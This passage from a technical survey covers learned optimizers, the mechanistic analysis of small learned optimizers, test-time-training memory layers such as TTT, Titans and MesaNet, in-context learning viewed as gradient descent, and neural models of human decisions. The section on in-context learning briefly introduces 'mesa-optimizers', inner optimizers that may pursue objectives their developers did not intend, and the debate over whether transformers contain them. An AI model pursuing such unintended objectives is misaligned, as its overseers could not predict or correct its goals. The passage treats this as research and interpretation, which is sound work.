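Better meta-training can widen the gap. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) note that the outer loop usually starts every training run from random parameters, so it uses much of its compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the base learner at the point of lowest loss in each run and starts most later runs from there. This alone made meta-training unstable, so ELO first trains the optimizer to imitate an expert optimizer such as Muon, then gradually switches to rewarding a low loss.

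Applying ELO to Celo2 produced an optimizer that beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-written ones. On ImageNet, the new optimizer trained a vision transformer to 76.4 percent accuracy, compared with 75.9 for the original Celo2 and 74.0 for AdamW. With ResNet-50, an older network design, the three were within 0.4 points of one another.

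Celo2 looks weaker in a comparison on smaller tasks. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) introduces an optimizer that took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train and tests it against several others. The table shows validation loss for the two language models, where lower is better, and accuracy in percent for the rest. When the new optimizer trained the language models, Adam updated the embeddings and output layer.

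| Task | Choi and colleagues' optimizer | VeLO | Celo2 | Adam, default | Adam, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny (loss) | 3.462 | 3.846 | 5.162 | 3.781 | 3.636 |
| GPT-Tiny (loss) | 4.280 | 4.229 | 4.540 | 4.285 | 4.270 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 31.15 | 35.20 | 15.88 | 25.36 | 32.40 |
| Average of nine graph networks | 76.44 | 75.38 | 74.49 | 73.78 | 74.21 |

Choi and colleagues ran Celo2 with fixed, recommended settings rather than tuning the learning rate for each task. On the image and graph tasks they used 0.001, which was the highest rate in Moudgil and colleagues' search but not the best one. Celo2 may therefore have done poorly mostly because it leaves the step size to the user. VeLO, which sets its own step size, did best on two of these tasks, but its meta-training had included vision transformers and CIFAR-100, so the image task was not entirely new to it.

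Choi and colleagues' optimizer also matched Adam on BERT-Base, a much larger language model, but this is weak evidence for the optimizer. Both reached a loss of 7.410, about twice that of the tiny model, so neither had trained BERT-Base well.

### How to take a small optimizer apart

Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose optimizers simple enough to analyze completely. Each was a recurrent network whose only input was the gradient of one parameter. The outer loop minimized the average training loss over a run, 200 steps long in most cases, and differentiated through the entire run to avoid truncation bias. They meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks:

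- Linear regression with randomly drawn data, where the loss surface is a simple bowl.
- The Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two parameters and a curved, narrow valley.
- A network with 8,577 parameters that separates two interlocking crescents of points.
- A network with 82,250 parameters that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST, where random batches of images make the gradients noisy.

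For comparison, they tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam on every task, trying 2,500 combinations of settings for each. The learned optimizers still had the lowest average loss on all four tasks. That measure favours fast early progress, and in linear regression, momentum kept lowering the loss late in the run.

The researchers first froze the optimizer's state, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting change in the parameter. Each familiar technique gives a recognizable curve. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens both ends of the line. Momentum shifts the whole line up or down, because the velocity adds the same amount whatever the current gradient. RMSProp changes the steepness. The steepness at a gradient of zero therefore gives an *effective learning rate* for any optimizer of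 this kind, even if no such number appears in its weights.

The second tool explains how the state changes. A *fixed point* is a state h\* that the network leaves unchanged when the gradient stays at a given value, here zero. The researchers found such points numerically, by searching for states that barely moved. Close to a fixed point, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear one. If d is the difference between the state and h\*, then

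d_new ≈ Jd + bg

The matrix J, called the *Jacobian*, contains the effect of each number in the old state on each number in the new one. The vector b contains the effect of the gradient. J mixes all the numbers together, but a change of coordinates separates them. For an eigenvalue β of J, there is a vector u with uᵀJ = βuᵀ. Multiplying the equation by uᵀ, and writing v for uᵀd and a for uᵀb, gives

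v_new ≈ βv + ag

This is the transition for momentum. The eigenvalue is the fraction of the velocity that survives each step, so 0.9 corresponds to a memory of about 10 steps and 0.99 to about 100. A state with N numbers gives N such equations. Near a fixed point, the learned optimizer is therefore a sum of N momentum optimizers, each with its own timescale and learning rate. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, in which case their magnitude sets the timescale.)

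Here is a small example with a state of two numbers:

h₁ ← 0.7h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.5g

h₂ ← 0.2h₁ + 0.7h₂ + 0.5g

Suppose that the readout is −0.01(h₁ + h₂). Neither number looks like a velocity, but adding the two lines gives

(h₁ + h₂) ← 0.9(h₁ + h₂) + g

The sum h₁ + h₂ is exactly a velocity with β = 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.01, so the six coefficients implement ordinary momentum. The other eigenvalue, 0.5, belongs to the difference h₁ − h₂, which the gradient never affects and the readout does not use.

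### The mechanisms they found

One of the optimizers meta-trained on linear regression was almost as simple as this example. A single eigenvalue stood apart from the rest, and its timescale and learning rate matched the best settings for momentum on that task, which the researchers could calculate exactly. When they ran only this part of the system, it behaved almost exactly like the full network. This is unusually strong evidence for the explanation, because the part it describes can replace the network. With more meta-training, the optimizer became better than momentum, and the explanation was no longer complete.

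Momentum also appeared in the best optimizers for all four tasks. For the first three tasks, the optimizer's state always settled at a single fixed point, and one or two eigenvalues accounted for most of its behaviour. The MNIST optimizer spread its momentum over several timescales. Researchers had already proposed a hand-written version, called aggregated momentum, in 2018.

Clipping was also common, and its strength depended on the task. On the Rosenbrock function, where a step out of the valley can produce a huge gradient, the curve flattened well within the range of gradients that occurred. In linear regression, it stayed nearly straight. The MNIST optimizer's curve bent back, so a very large gradient caused a smaller change than a moderately large one. The same shape appeared each time the researchers repeated meta-training from a different random start, but they could not explain what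 it was for.

Two of the optimizers, for linear regression and MNIST, contained a learning-rate schedule even though they did not receive the step number, which engineers usually use to define one. Each network's state started away from its fixed point and drifted towards it even when the gradient was zero. The readout ignored the directions of this drift, so the drift did not move the parameters directly. But it changed the steepness of the curve relating the update to the gradient, so the effective learning rate first rose and then fell, as in many hand-written schedules.

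The clearest novelty was how the optimizers adapted to large gradients. Holding the gradient at a nonzero value moved the fixed point, and for the first three tasks, the fixed points for different gradients formed an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients pulled the state towards one end of the S, where the effective learning rate was lower, and smaller gradients let it return to the middle. RMSProp achieves a similar effect by dividing by an average of squared gradients, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues found no such division in the learned optimizers.

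This adaptation may explain part of the learned optimizers' advantage over momentum. The lowest effective learning rates on the S-shaped curve roughly matched the best fixed rate for momentum. The researchers suggest that momentum must use a rate that is safe for the largest gradients, while the learned optimizers could take larger steps when gradients were small.

The MNIST optimizer used a different mechanism. Even with a gradient of zero, it had a line of fixed points, each with a different effective learning rate. Its state could stop anywhere along the line, so it could keep a separate learning rate for each parameter. On average, it used much lower rates for biases (the constant terms in a layer) than for weights, and higher rates for later layers than earlier ones. It had no input that identified the layer or the type of parameter. It may have distinguished them by the size of the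 gradients, but the researchers stress that the evidence for this is only correlational.

The analysis has other gaps. It covers only the best optimizer for each task, and the researchers removed a mechanism to measure its contribution only in the momentum example. They also say they lack a complete picture of how the mechanisms work together. Someone who knows all the mechanisms still can't write down a formula that performs as well as the network, but they can predict how the optimizer will respond to a run of large gradients, which they couldn't do by reading its weights.

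### Do the same tools work on larger optimizers?

The plots worked because each optimizer had one input and one output. Celo2's network has more than a dozen inputs per parameter, so a curve of its output against one input holds only for one setting of the others. Orthogonalization makes the response harder to plot, because the change to one parameter then depends on the gradients of every other parameter in the same matrix.

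Fixed points, on the other hand, are hardly needed to understand Celo2's memory. The network has no hidden state. All its information about the past is in running averages that people defined, and its timescales are the decay rates in the code. The remaining question is how a network with a few hundred weights combines those averages. VeLO would be much harder to analyze with either tool. It has a hidden state for every weight matrix, and those states influence one another through the shared signal. One of its inputs, the fraction of training completed, changes throughout a run, so an analyst would have to hold it constant to find a fixed point.

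Some newer designs take even more input. *GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025) gives a learned optimizer the separate gradients for individual training examples instead of their average. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average is zero, just as it is when both gradients are zero. But the gradients in the first case differ widely, and such differences carry information about the curvature of the loss. Gelberg and colleagues prove that some useful functions can't be computed from the average alone. Optimizers built with their network needed up to 4.63 times fewer steps than Adam. They are harder to interpret, though, because their input contains a whole set of gradients, so no one can draw the update rule as a curve.

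Another approach is to study the updates a learned optimizer makes rather than the network that produces them. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) does this using symmetries of the model being trained. For example, if a model multiplies its input by two parameters in turn, ŷ = abx, scaling a up and b down by the same factor doesn't change the output or the loss. As a result, a times the gradient for a always equals b times the gradient for b. Gradient descent's updates obey this constraint. Learned optimizers and the symbolic optimizer Lion broke such constraints far more than Adam did, and the largest violations almost always came during the rapid early drop in the loss. This is a useful clue about how learned optimizers differ, but it doesn't show that breaking the constraints makes them fast.

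Building an optimizer with readable parts may be easier than working out how an opaque one works. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (Samanta and Williamson, 2025) proposes giving learned optimizers a few inputs with clear meanings: whether the loss is drifting steadily, how noisy it is, and whether the updates keep pushing in the same direction. A person could then see what the optimizer was responding to, though not necessarily why it responded as it did.

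Choi and colleagues' optimizer has a readable output instead. It stores the latest gradient and several averages of older ones, each covering a longer stretch of time. For each group of up to 256 parameters, a network gives every stored average a coefficient, and the update is minus the weighted sum:

Δx = −(α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_H S_H)

Here S₁ is the latest gradient and S_H the oldest average. Momentum is also a weighted sum of past gradients, but its weights are fixed, shrinking by a factor of β with each step into the past. The learned optimizer's coefficients changed during training and differed between groups. An engineer can see how much of any update came from recent gradients and how much from old ones.

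The design also makes experiments easy. When Choi and colleagues made all the coefficients equal early in the training of a small image classifier, but kept the overall scale set by the network, the average training loss over the run rose by about 17 percent. In a vision transformer, with the overall scale fixed, all three runs with learned coefficients finished, while all three with equal coefficients diverged. The coefficients matter and are simple to read, but the network that sets them is not simple to read, and the same is true of the network that sets DiscoRL's targets.

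## What happens when a sequence model learns its own inner loss?

Training usually ends before anyone uses a model, but some recent language models keep training a small part of themselves as they read. These models can handle long texts with less computation than a standard transformer. People write the formula for the inner loss that drives this training, but the outer loop learns the quantities that the formula compares. A person can therefore read the formula but not what those quantities represent.

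### A memory that trains while it reads

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, called the *context*. The standard design, the *transformer*, computes three vectors from every token: a key, a value and a query. It stores all the keys and values. When a new token arrives, the model compares that token's query with every stored key and averages the stored values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. This operation, *attention*, keeps the whole context available, but the time per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network instead compresses the context into a fixed-size state, so its time per token stays constant, but it has to discard information.

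Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, turned that state into a small model f with weights W, and trained it on every token with the loss

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

Here x is the vector that represents the token inside the network. The matrix θ_K turns it into a key, and θ_V turns it into a value. The loss is the squared error that f makes when it reconstructs the value from the key. For each token, the layer takes one gradient step with learning rate η,

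W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

and outputs f(θ_Q x_t; W_t), the updated memory's answer to the query. Sun and colleagues call this a *test-time training* (TTT) layer because W keeps changing after the developers have finished training the network. Every new text starts again from the same W₀.

The developers wrote the squared error and the gradient step, and chose matrices to produce the keys, values and queries. The outer loop learns the numbers in those matrices, along with W₀ and a small function that sets η for each token. For example, it can learn a θ_V that leaves out information not worth storing.

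The outer loop is the ordinary training of the language model, with next-token prediction as the meta-objective. Backpropagation through the inner steps gives the meta-gradient. Each text is a complete dataset for the inner loop, so any large collection of texts supplies a huge number of inner training runs. This removes a major drawback of the earlier methods, which needed a separate task or a long training run for every trial.

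### One loss, three memories

Suppose that keys have two numbers and values have one. The memory is linear, so its answer to a key k is W·k. W starts at (0, 0) and η is ½. The gradient of the loss is 2(W·k − v)k, so each step adds (v − W·k)k to W. The text has three tokens:

1. The first has key (1, 0) and value 3. The memory's answer is 0, and W becomes (3, 0).
2. The second has key (0, 1) and value 5. W becomes (3, 5).
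3. The third has key (1, 0) again, but value 4. The memory's answer is 3, which is too low by 1, and W becomes (4, 5).

The new value has replaced the old one. These steps are slow on parallel hardware, because each gradient depends on the result of the previous step. A faster method computes every gradient at the starting point, where W is zero. The memory's answer is then always zero, so each step adds v·k, and the answer to a query q is

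Σ v_s (k_s·q)

This is the formula for *linear attention*, a variant of attention that needs less compute and leaves out the softmax, the function that turns match scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Sun and colleagues prove that any linear memory that starts at zero and uses η = ½ is identical to linear attention. In the example, W ends at (7, 5), and the query (1, 0) returns the sum of the two values stored under that key.

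One could also look for the W that minimizes the total loss over all three tokens. The mean minimizes squared error, so this W returns 3.5.

| Method | Final W | Answer to the query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients computed at the start (linear attention) | (7, 5) | 7 |
| One gradient step after another | (4, 5) | 4 |
| Exact minimum of the total loss | (3.5, 5) | 3.5 |

The loss, keys and values are the same in every row, so a reader needs the update rule as well as the loss to know what the layer stores.

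### What the layers gain, and which parts produce the gain

Sun and colleagues compromised between the first two methods by taking gradients at a point that they recomputed every 16 tokens. They measured how each design change affected the *perplexity* of a language model with 125 million parameters. A perplexity of 11 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens.

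| Change | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 15.91 |
| Better implementation, equivalent to a TTT layer | 15.23 |
| Learned W₀ | 15.27 |
| Normalization and a shortcut connection in the memory | 14.05 |
| Gradients recomputed every 16 tokens, not once per 2,048 | 12.35 |
| Learned η | 11.99 |
| Different surrounding network | 11.09 |

The largest gain came from the hand-written update schedule. Learning η helped by 0.36, and learning W₀ slightly hurt, although the later versions could not train stably without it. The comparison doesn't show how much the learned part of the loss contributes, because every version, including linear attention, uses learned matrices for keys, values and queries.

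The main experiments used models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With a context of 2,000 tokens, TTT layers with a linear memory performed about as well as a transformer and Mamba, a leading recurrent network, for the same training compute. At 8,000 tokens, TTT layers clearly beat Mamba. The transformer still reached good perplexity at every model size but needed more compute, so the advantage of TTT layers over it was mainly efficiency. In tests with up to 32,000 tokens, TTT layers and the transformer kept improving with more context, while Mamba stopped improving after 16,000.

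At 2,000 tokens, a training step took 0.27 seconds with the linear memory and 0.30 seconds with the transformer. At equal compute, replacing the linear memory with a two-layer network helped in long contexts but hurt in short ones. The two-layer network also ran much more slowly than its number of operations would suggest, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether such memories are worth the extra running time.

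### Titans, MesaNet and their successors

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, kept the squared-error loss and gave the memory a more elaborate optimizer:

S_t = β_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

W_t = (1 − α_t) W_{t−1} + S_t

S is the velocity term used in momentum. After a token with a large gradient, S keeps changing the memory for several more tokens, which may belong to the same event. The factor α_t erases a fraction of the memory at each token, because a memory of fixed size fills up. In the example above, the keys have two numbers, so the memory can hold only two independent associations. The network computes α, β and η from each token, much as Choi and colleagues' optimizer computes its coefficients.

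Titans combines this memory with ordinary attention over recent tokens. Behrouz and colleagues at Google trained models with 170 to 760 million parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens. They report that Titans outperformed transformers with the same context window and was competitive with transformers that attended to the entire context. It also worked on contexts of more than two million tokens in tests of finding one fact hidden in the text.

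*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) tested a small reimplementation of Titans, because Google had not released the code. When filling in missing words in news articles, it was right 5.51 percent of the time, against 5.58 percent for a comparable transformer and 5.23 percent for Titans without its memory. On film recommendations, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, just below the 0.45 of an established model. In both tests, the memory mostly made up for the performance lost by cutting the input into short chunks. The tests were too small to settle how well the full-size design works.

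Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the network and trained only the memory on its inner loss. Accuracy had barely changed after 50 passes through the data, and it slowly declined with further training. They suggest that the frozen key and value matrices no longer suited the changing memory. If so, the inner loss is useful only with the matrices that the outer loop fitted to it.

*MesaNet* (2025) aims for the exact minimum instead of taking gradient steps. It develops a layer that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, designed to minimize the squared error over all tokens so far, plus a small penalty on large weights. The solution is

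W = (Σ v_s k_sᵀ)(Σ k_s k_sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

where λ controls the penalty. The first factor is linear attention. The second corrects for keys that repeat or overlap, and when the penalty is small it turns the 7 in the example into 3.5. The 2023 layer had to update the inverse one token at a time, which made training slow. MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves such equations approximately in a series of steps. More steps take more computation and give a more accurate answer.

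*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to the whole system, describing both architectures and optimizers as nested memories that compress different things, such as tokens or gradients, and change at different speeds. On this view, Adam's running averages are also a memory. The paper's architecture, Hope, combines a self-modifying version of Titans with a series of memories that update at different rates. It improved long-context reasoning and continual learning (learning new things without losing old ones).

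Squared error is still the usual inner loss, according to *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), but several papers from 2026 change what the memory trains on. The models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) use −f(k)·v, which is lower when the memory's output points in the same direction as the value. With a linear memory, the gradient of this loss doesn't depend on the memory's weights W, so plain gradient steps would reduce to linear attention. The loss also has no minimum, because doubling W doubles its size, so it doesn't measure how accurately the memory reproduces a value. The language models in that paper use momentum, Muon and a rescaling of the weights in the inner loop.

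*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the learned value with the network's own internal representation of the next position, which ties the inner loss more closely to the model's task. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) instead changes the meta-objective, adding questions during training so that the network learns which information it will need later. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) needs no learned keys or values. It trains some of a language model's weights to predict a text, then removes the text from the input. The inner loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so the loss values have a clear meaning.

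### Is there an inner loss in an ordinary transformer?

Ordinary transformer language models also often perform a new task better when the prompt includes a few examples of it, although none of their weights change. This ability, *in-context learning*, might come from an inner training process that nobody designed. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out a gradient step on a regression loss.

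Sun and colleagues proved that every linear attention layer equals a gradient step on a squared error for some choice of keys and values, so being able to describe a layer this way is weak evidence by itself. It matters more whether the keys and values in a trained network form a sensible learning problem.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained to predict the next point in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each point s was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the network could not memorize it and had to estimate it from the points so far. A statistician would look for the matrix Φ that minimizes

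L(Φ) = Σ ½‖s_{t+1} − Φs_t‖²

A network with a single linear attention layer, given the points already grouped in pairs, learned to do almost exactly one gradient step on L. Its weights had the pattern the researchers had derived in advance, with earlier points as keys and the points that followed them as values.

The researchers compressed the description of a six-layer linear network from 3,200 numbers per attention head to 16. Averaging the compressed weights with the trained ones hardly affected performance. But the researchers still found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimization procedure, so a short description of a network doesn't necessarily explain how it works.

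The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Linear probes could recover the next point more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, as expected if each layer improved an estimate. Probes also found the current point multiplied by an inverse matrix like the one in MesaNet, a quantity that appears in the proposed algorithm. As with DiscoRL's predictions, these results show that the information is present but not how the network uses it.

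Performance also supports the case. With longer context, the errors of transformers with three and seven layers fell in almost the same way as those of the proposed algorithm after three and seven steps, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers. In another test, they trained linear attention layers to imitate the standard ones and swapped them in one at a time. With large enough inputs, this made little difference except in the first layer, which has the different function of joining each point to the one before it, creating the pairs that the later layers learn from.

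This account also explains a mistake the trained networks made when the researchers gave them regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The first layer joined every neighbouring pair, including unrelated ones such as y₁ and x₂. The error rose briefly before it fell, a pattern that others had seen in large language models. Ordinary least squares made the same mistake when given the same pairs.

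### Does a fixed gradient step count as optimization?

Von Oswald and colleagues call the inner process a *mesa-optimizer*, an AI safety term for an optimizer that arises inside a trained model, possibly with an objective its developers did not intend. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, quotes the commenter nostalgebraist, who objects that the networks are not optimizers in any useful sense.

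For a linear model, the gradient of the squared error is the error times the input, up to a constant. A network can compute this product without having a procedure for differentiating a loss. Under absolute error, the step would use only the sign of the error, and the network has no way to switch to that rule. Nostalgebraist accepts that the transformers implement gradient descent on squared error, but not that they contain a general method that happens to target squared error. If an optimizer does not have to be able to change objectives, any program can be called one, because we can always choose a function that is highest when the program does what it already does.

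The objection limits the conclusion but doesn't undermine the experiments. A fixed rule is still enough to predict how the network's errors change with context, but it isn't evidence that the network could optimize other objectives. It also isn't obvious what such evidence would look like. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) says it is hard to define mathematically what it would mean to learn gradient descent for general functions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the evidence overwhelming for simple supervised tasks but says that very little work has examined more complex ones.

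Real language models may work differently. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the constructed networks need key and query matrices with more than 99.99 percent of their entries equal to zero, while the matrices in LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, are much less sparse. This argument is not decisive, because a change of coordinates can spread a simple mechanism over many weights, as in the earlier example of momentum hidden in two numbers.

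In behavioural tests, Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA's answers depended on the order of the examples in the prompt, whereas gradient descent on a batch gives the same result in any order. This rules out an exact match with ordinary batch training, but not every inner learning rule, since reordering the examples would also change the accidental pairs in von Oswald and colleagues' networks. Shen and colleagues also found that putting examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from training on the same examples. They regard the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

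### A declared loss and an inferred one

With a TTT layer, researchers know the loss but have to find out what the layer's keys and values mean. Von Oswald and colleagues generated their own sequences, so they knew what the points in them meant but had to infer the loss. In an ordinary language model, researchers know neither the inner loss nor the meaning of the data it is computed on.

A declared loss can be measured at every token. Sun and colleagues found that each inner step reduced the loss and that the memory improved further as the text went on. But as with other learned losses, its size is of little use for comparing models. If a linear memory started at zero, halving every number in θ_V would cut its loss to a quarter, although the memory would store the same information.

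The memory in a TTT layer is also a separate object, so an engineer can freeze it, replace its loss and retrain the network, or clear it and see which predictions change. *ATLAS* (2025), a related design that trains on a window of tokens rather than one at a time, uses the name "test time memorization" instead of "test-time training" because typically nothing learned persists after the memory is cleared. An ordinary transformer has no separate memory to manipulate in these ways, because its inner model, if it has one, exists only in activations that the network also uses for other purposes. The same limitation applies to the attention layers in Titans, which learn from the context alongside the memory and have no declared loss.

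## How much accuracy does each replaced part buy in models of human choice?

A learned optimizer or update rule usually replaces several design decisions at once, so it is hard to tell how much each replacement contributed. This is easier to tell in psychologists' models of human choice, which consist of a few named formulas, such as one for how much people value money. Researchers can replace one formula at a time with a neural network and measure how much better the model predicts recorded choices.

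Gradient descent fits these networks directly to people's choices, with no outer loop, so every training example has a known answer, which is never the case for a learned loss.

### From expected utility to an unconstrained network

Suppose someone has to choose between gamble A, an 80 percent chance of 4 dollars, and gamble B, 3 dollars for certain. On average A pays 3.20 dollars, so a person who cared only about average winnings would take A. *Expected utility theory* allows for the fact that a second dollar may matter less than the first. It gives a gamble the value

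V = Σ u(x_i) p_i

where x_i are the payoffs, p_i their probabilities and u is a curve that turns money into subjective value. If u is the square root, A is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and B is worth 1.73, so B is better. *Prospect theory* also replaces each probability p with a subjective weight π(p). If people treat 80 percent as if it were 70, A falls to 1.4.

People don't always choose the option they value more, so a further formula turns the two values into a choice probability:

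P(A) = exp(ηV(A)) / (exp(ηV(A)) + exp(ηV(B)))

The number η measures how consistent people are. With η = 1, the predicted share of people who choose A is 55 percent under average winnings, 47 percent under expected utility and 42 percent under prospect theory.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 such problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They then handed the theory over to networks in stages:

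1. One network learns u, and the rest of expected utility theory stays in place.
2. Another network learns π, which gives a learned version of prospect theory.
3. A single network computes V(A) from all of A's payoffs and probabilities, so it no longer has to multiply and add.
4. A network receives both gambles and outputs the choice probability, so the value of A can depend on what B offers.

The learned u predicted choices better than any curve theorists had proposed, but it had a familiar shape, flattening as the sums grew and treating gains and losses differently. The learned π gave extra weight to medium and low probabilities, though much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Replacing these two formulas therefore improved the fit without changing the theory much.

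Relaxing the structure helped more. The third stage reduced the squared error by more than the step from expected utility to prospect theory, and the fourth stage brought the largest improvement. The table shows how often each model predicted which gamble the majority would choose, on problems the researchers had not used for fitting.

| Model | What the networks learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | u | 81.41% |
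| Prospect theory | u and π | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of u and π, and when to use each | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Everything | 84.81% |

These accuracies have a ceiling below 100 percent. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), an average of 16 people answered each problem. If 60 percent of all people prefer A, a sample of 16 people who choose once each will still favour B about one time in seven, and no theory can predict when that will happen.

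### The readable theory behind the best network

The unconstrained network showed that context matters but not how, so Peterson and colleagues went back to the formula Σ u(x_i)π(p_i) and let u and π depend on other parts of the problem. Accuracy barely improved when u could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but it improved markedly when u could also depend on the payoffs of the competing gamble.

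They then looked for the problems on which the unconstrained network had the biggest advantage. In many of these, one gamble was *dominated*, meaning that its every outcome was worse than every outcome of the other. Others set likely losses against high uncertainty. These patterns led to the mixture of theories in the table. It contains two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight, and two probability curves, one a straight line and one that overweights low probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and determine how to mix the curves. When one gamble is dominated, the model instead predicts a fixed probability.

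The mixture matched the unconstrained network on squared error and needed less data. On accuracy, it closed 1.8 points of the 2.5-point gap between learned prospect theory and the unconstrained network. A person can plot all four curves and recognise them from older theories. The networks that mix them are harder to interpret, although Peterson and colleagues found that the highest, lowest and spread of payoffs best predicted which utility curve the model used. The fixed probability for dominated gambles is the least satisfying part, because it could reflect participants' inattention as easily as a strategy.

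The 2.5-point gain in accuracy does not reflect how far off each prediction is. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) reports that the best predictive models reduce squared error by nearly 50 percent compared with the modern version of prospect theory. It contrasts this with an earlier dataset in which people named the sure sum they considered equal to a gamble, where no model could have reduced prospect theory's error by more than about 5 percent. People in that experiment judged one gamble at a time, so a competing gamble could not influence them, which may account for part of the difference.

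Some of the stages don't need a network. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports a search over formulas on 8,931 problems from the same data collection. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory reached 82.4 percent, about the same as the 82.33 percent of the learned version, which has two networks inside a fixed structure. The problem sets differ slightly, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the networks add little that a good formula can't express.

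### Replacing the parts of a learning model

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a task that, unlike choosing between described gambles, involves learning. On each of 150 trials, participants picked one of four options and received between 1 and 100 points. The average payoff of each option drifted over time. The final dataset covers 862 people and 617,871 choices.

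The standard model of such behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. It keeps one value Q for each option and updates the value of the chosen option after each reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Eckstein and colleagues compared dozens of variants of this model. The best one also let the values of unchosen options fade and included a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice regardless of reward. They then replaced its parts with networks and tested every model on people whose choices they had not used for fitting. Random guessing would predict 25 percent of choices correctly.

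| Model | What changes | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written model | – | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Networks replace the update formulas but get the same inputs | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The networks also see the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The networks keep their own memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unconstrained recurrent network | No hand-written structure | 68.3% |

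Replacing the formulas gained 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The network in RL-ANN could have learned any function of the old value and the new reward, but it learned a nearly linear rule much like the one above. The hand-written formula was therefore already about as good as any function of those two inputs. Almost all of the 7.7-point gap came from what the model could remember and compare.

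People preferred options whose rewards had just risen. The standard model's memory is too small to produce that preference because it keeps only a single running average of an option's rewards. Suppose an option starts with a value of 50 and α is 0.5. Its value is 52.5 after rewards of 40 and then 60, and 62.5 after rewards of 80 and then 60. The standard model is therefore more likely to repeat the choice after the falling rewards. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN both reproduced people's preference.

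Memory-ANN keeps a good deal of structure. Separate modules process rewards and past choices, the model adds their outputs, and the same rule applies to all four options. Removing any of these constraints didn't improve its predictions. Because the reward module is separate, the researchers could plot it. The module converts the latest reward into a value along an S-shaped curve instead of averaging rewards, and the memory adjusts the curve. The strongest pattern in the memory controls how steep the curve is, and therefore how sensitive the person currently is to differences in reward. This pattern also predicted how quickly people responded, although the model had never received response times.

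This reading is incomplete because weaker patterns in the memory shift and stretch the curve in other ways. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to everybody, so some of what looks like memory may reflect differences between people, although their additional analyses indicate that these differences can't explain the main result. A hand-built model provides further support. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets from a related kind of task and found that a fast working memory combined with a slower habit explained people's learning better than standard reinforcement learning.

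### Networks with one to four units

Another way to get a readable model is to drop the hand-written structure and shrink the network until a person can plot everything it does. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) did this in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* for six reward-learning tasks, three performed by animals and three by people. Each unit in these networks is one number the network carries from trial to trial, so it plays the same role as a value Q.

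On the animal tasks, networks with one to four units predicted individual choices better than over 30 classical models. Two units were enough to model monkeys that had to notice when the better of two options changed, but four were needed for mice in a more complicated task. Larger networks did no better on these tasks. For human behaviour, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, although those with two to four still beat every classical model that tracked the same number of variables. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements were modest.

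A network with only one or two units still has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a classical model, and it needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal to predict choices more accurately than the classical model. Most experiments on people have fewer trials than that. The researchers therefore trained a large network on all the subjects, then trained a tiny one to imitate its predictions for a single subject. In one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

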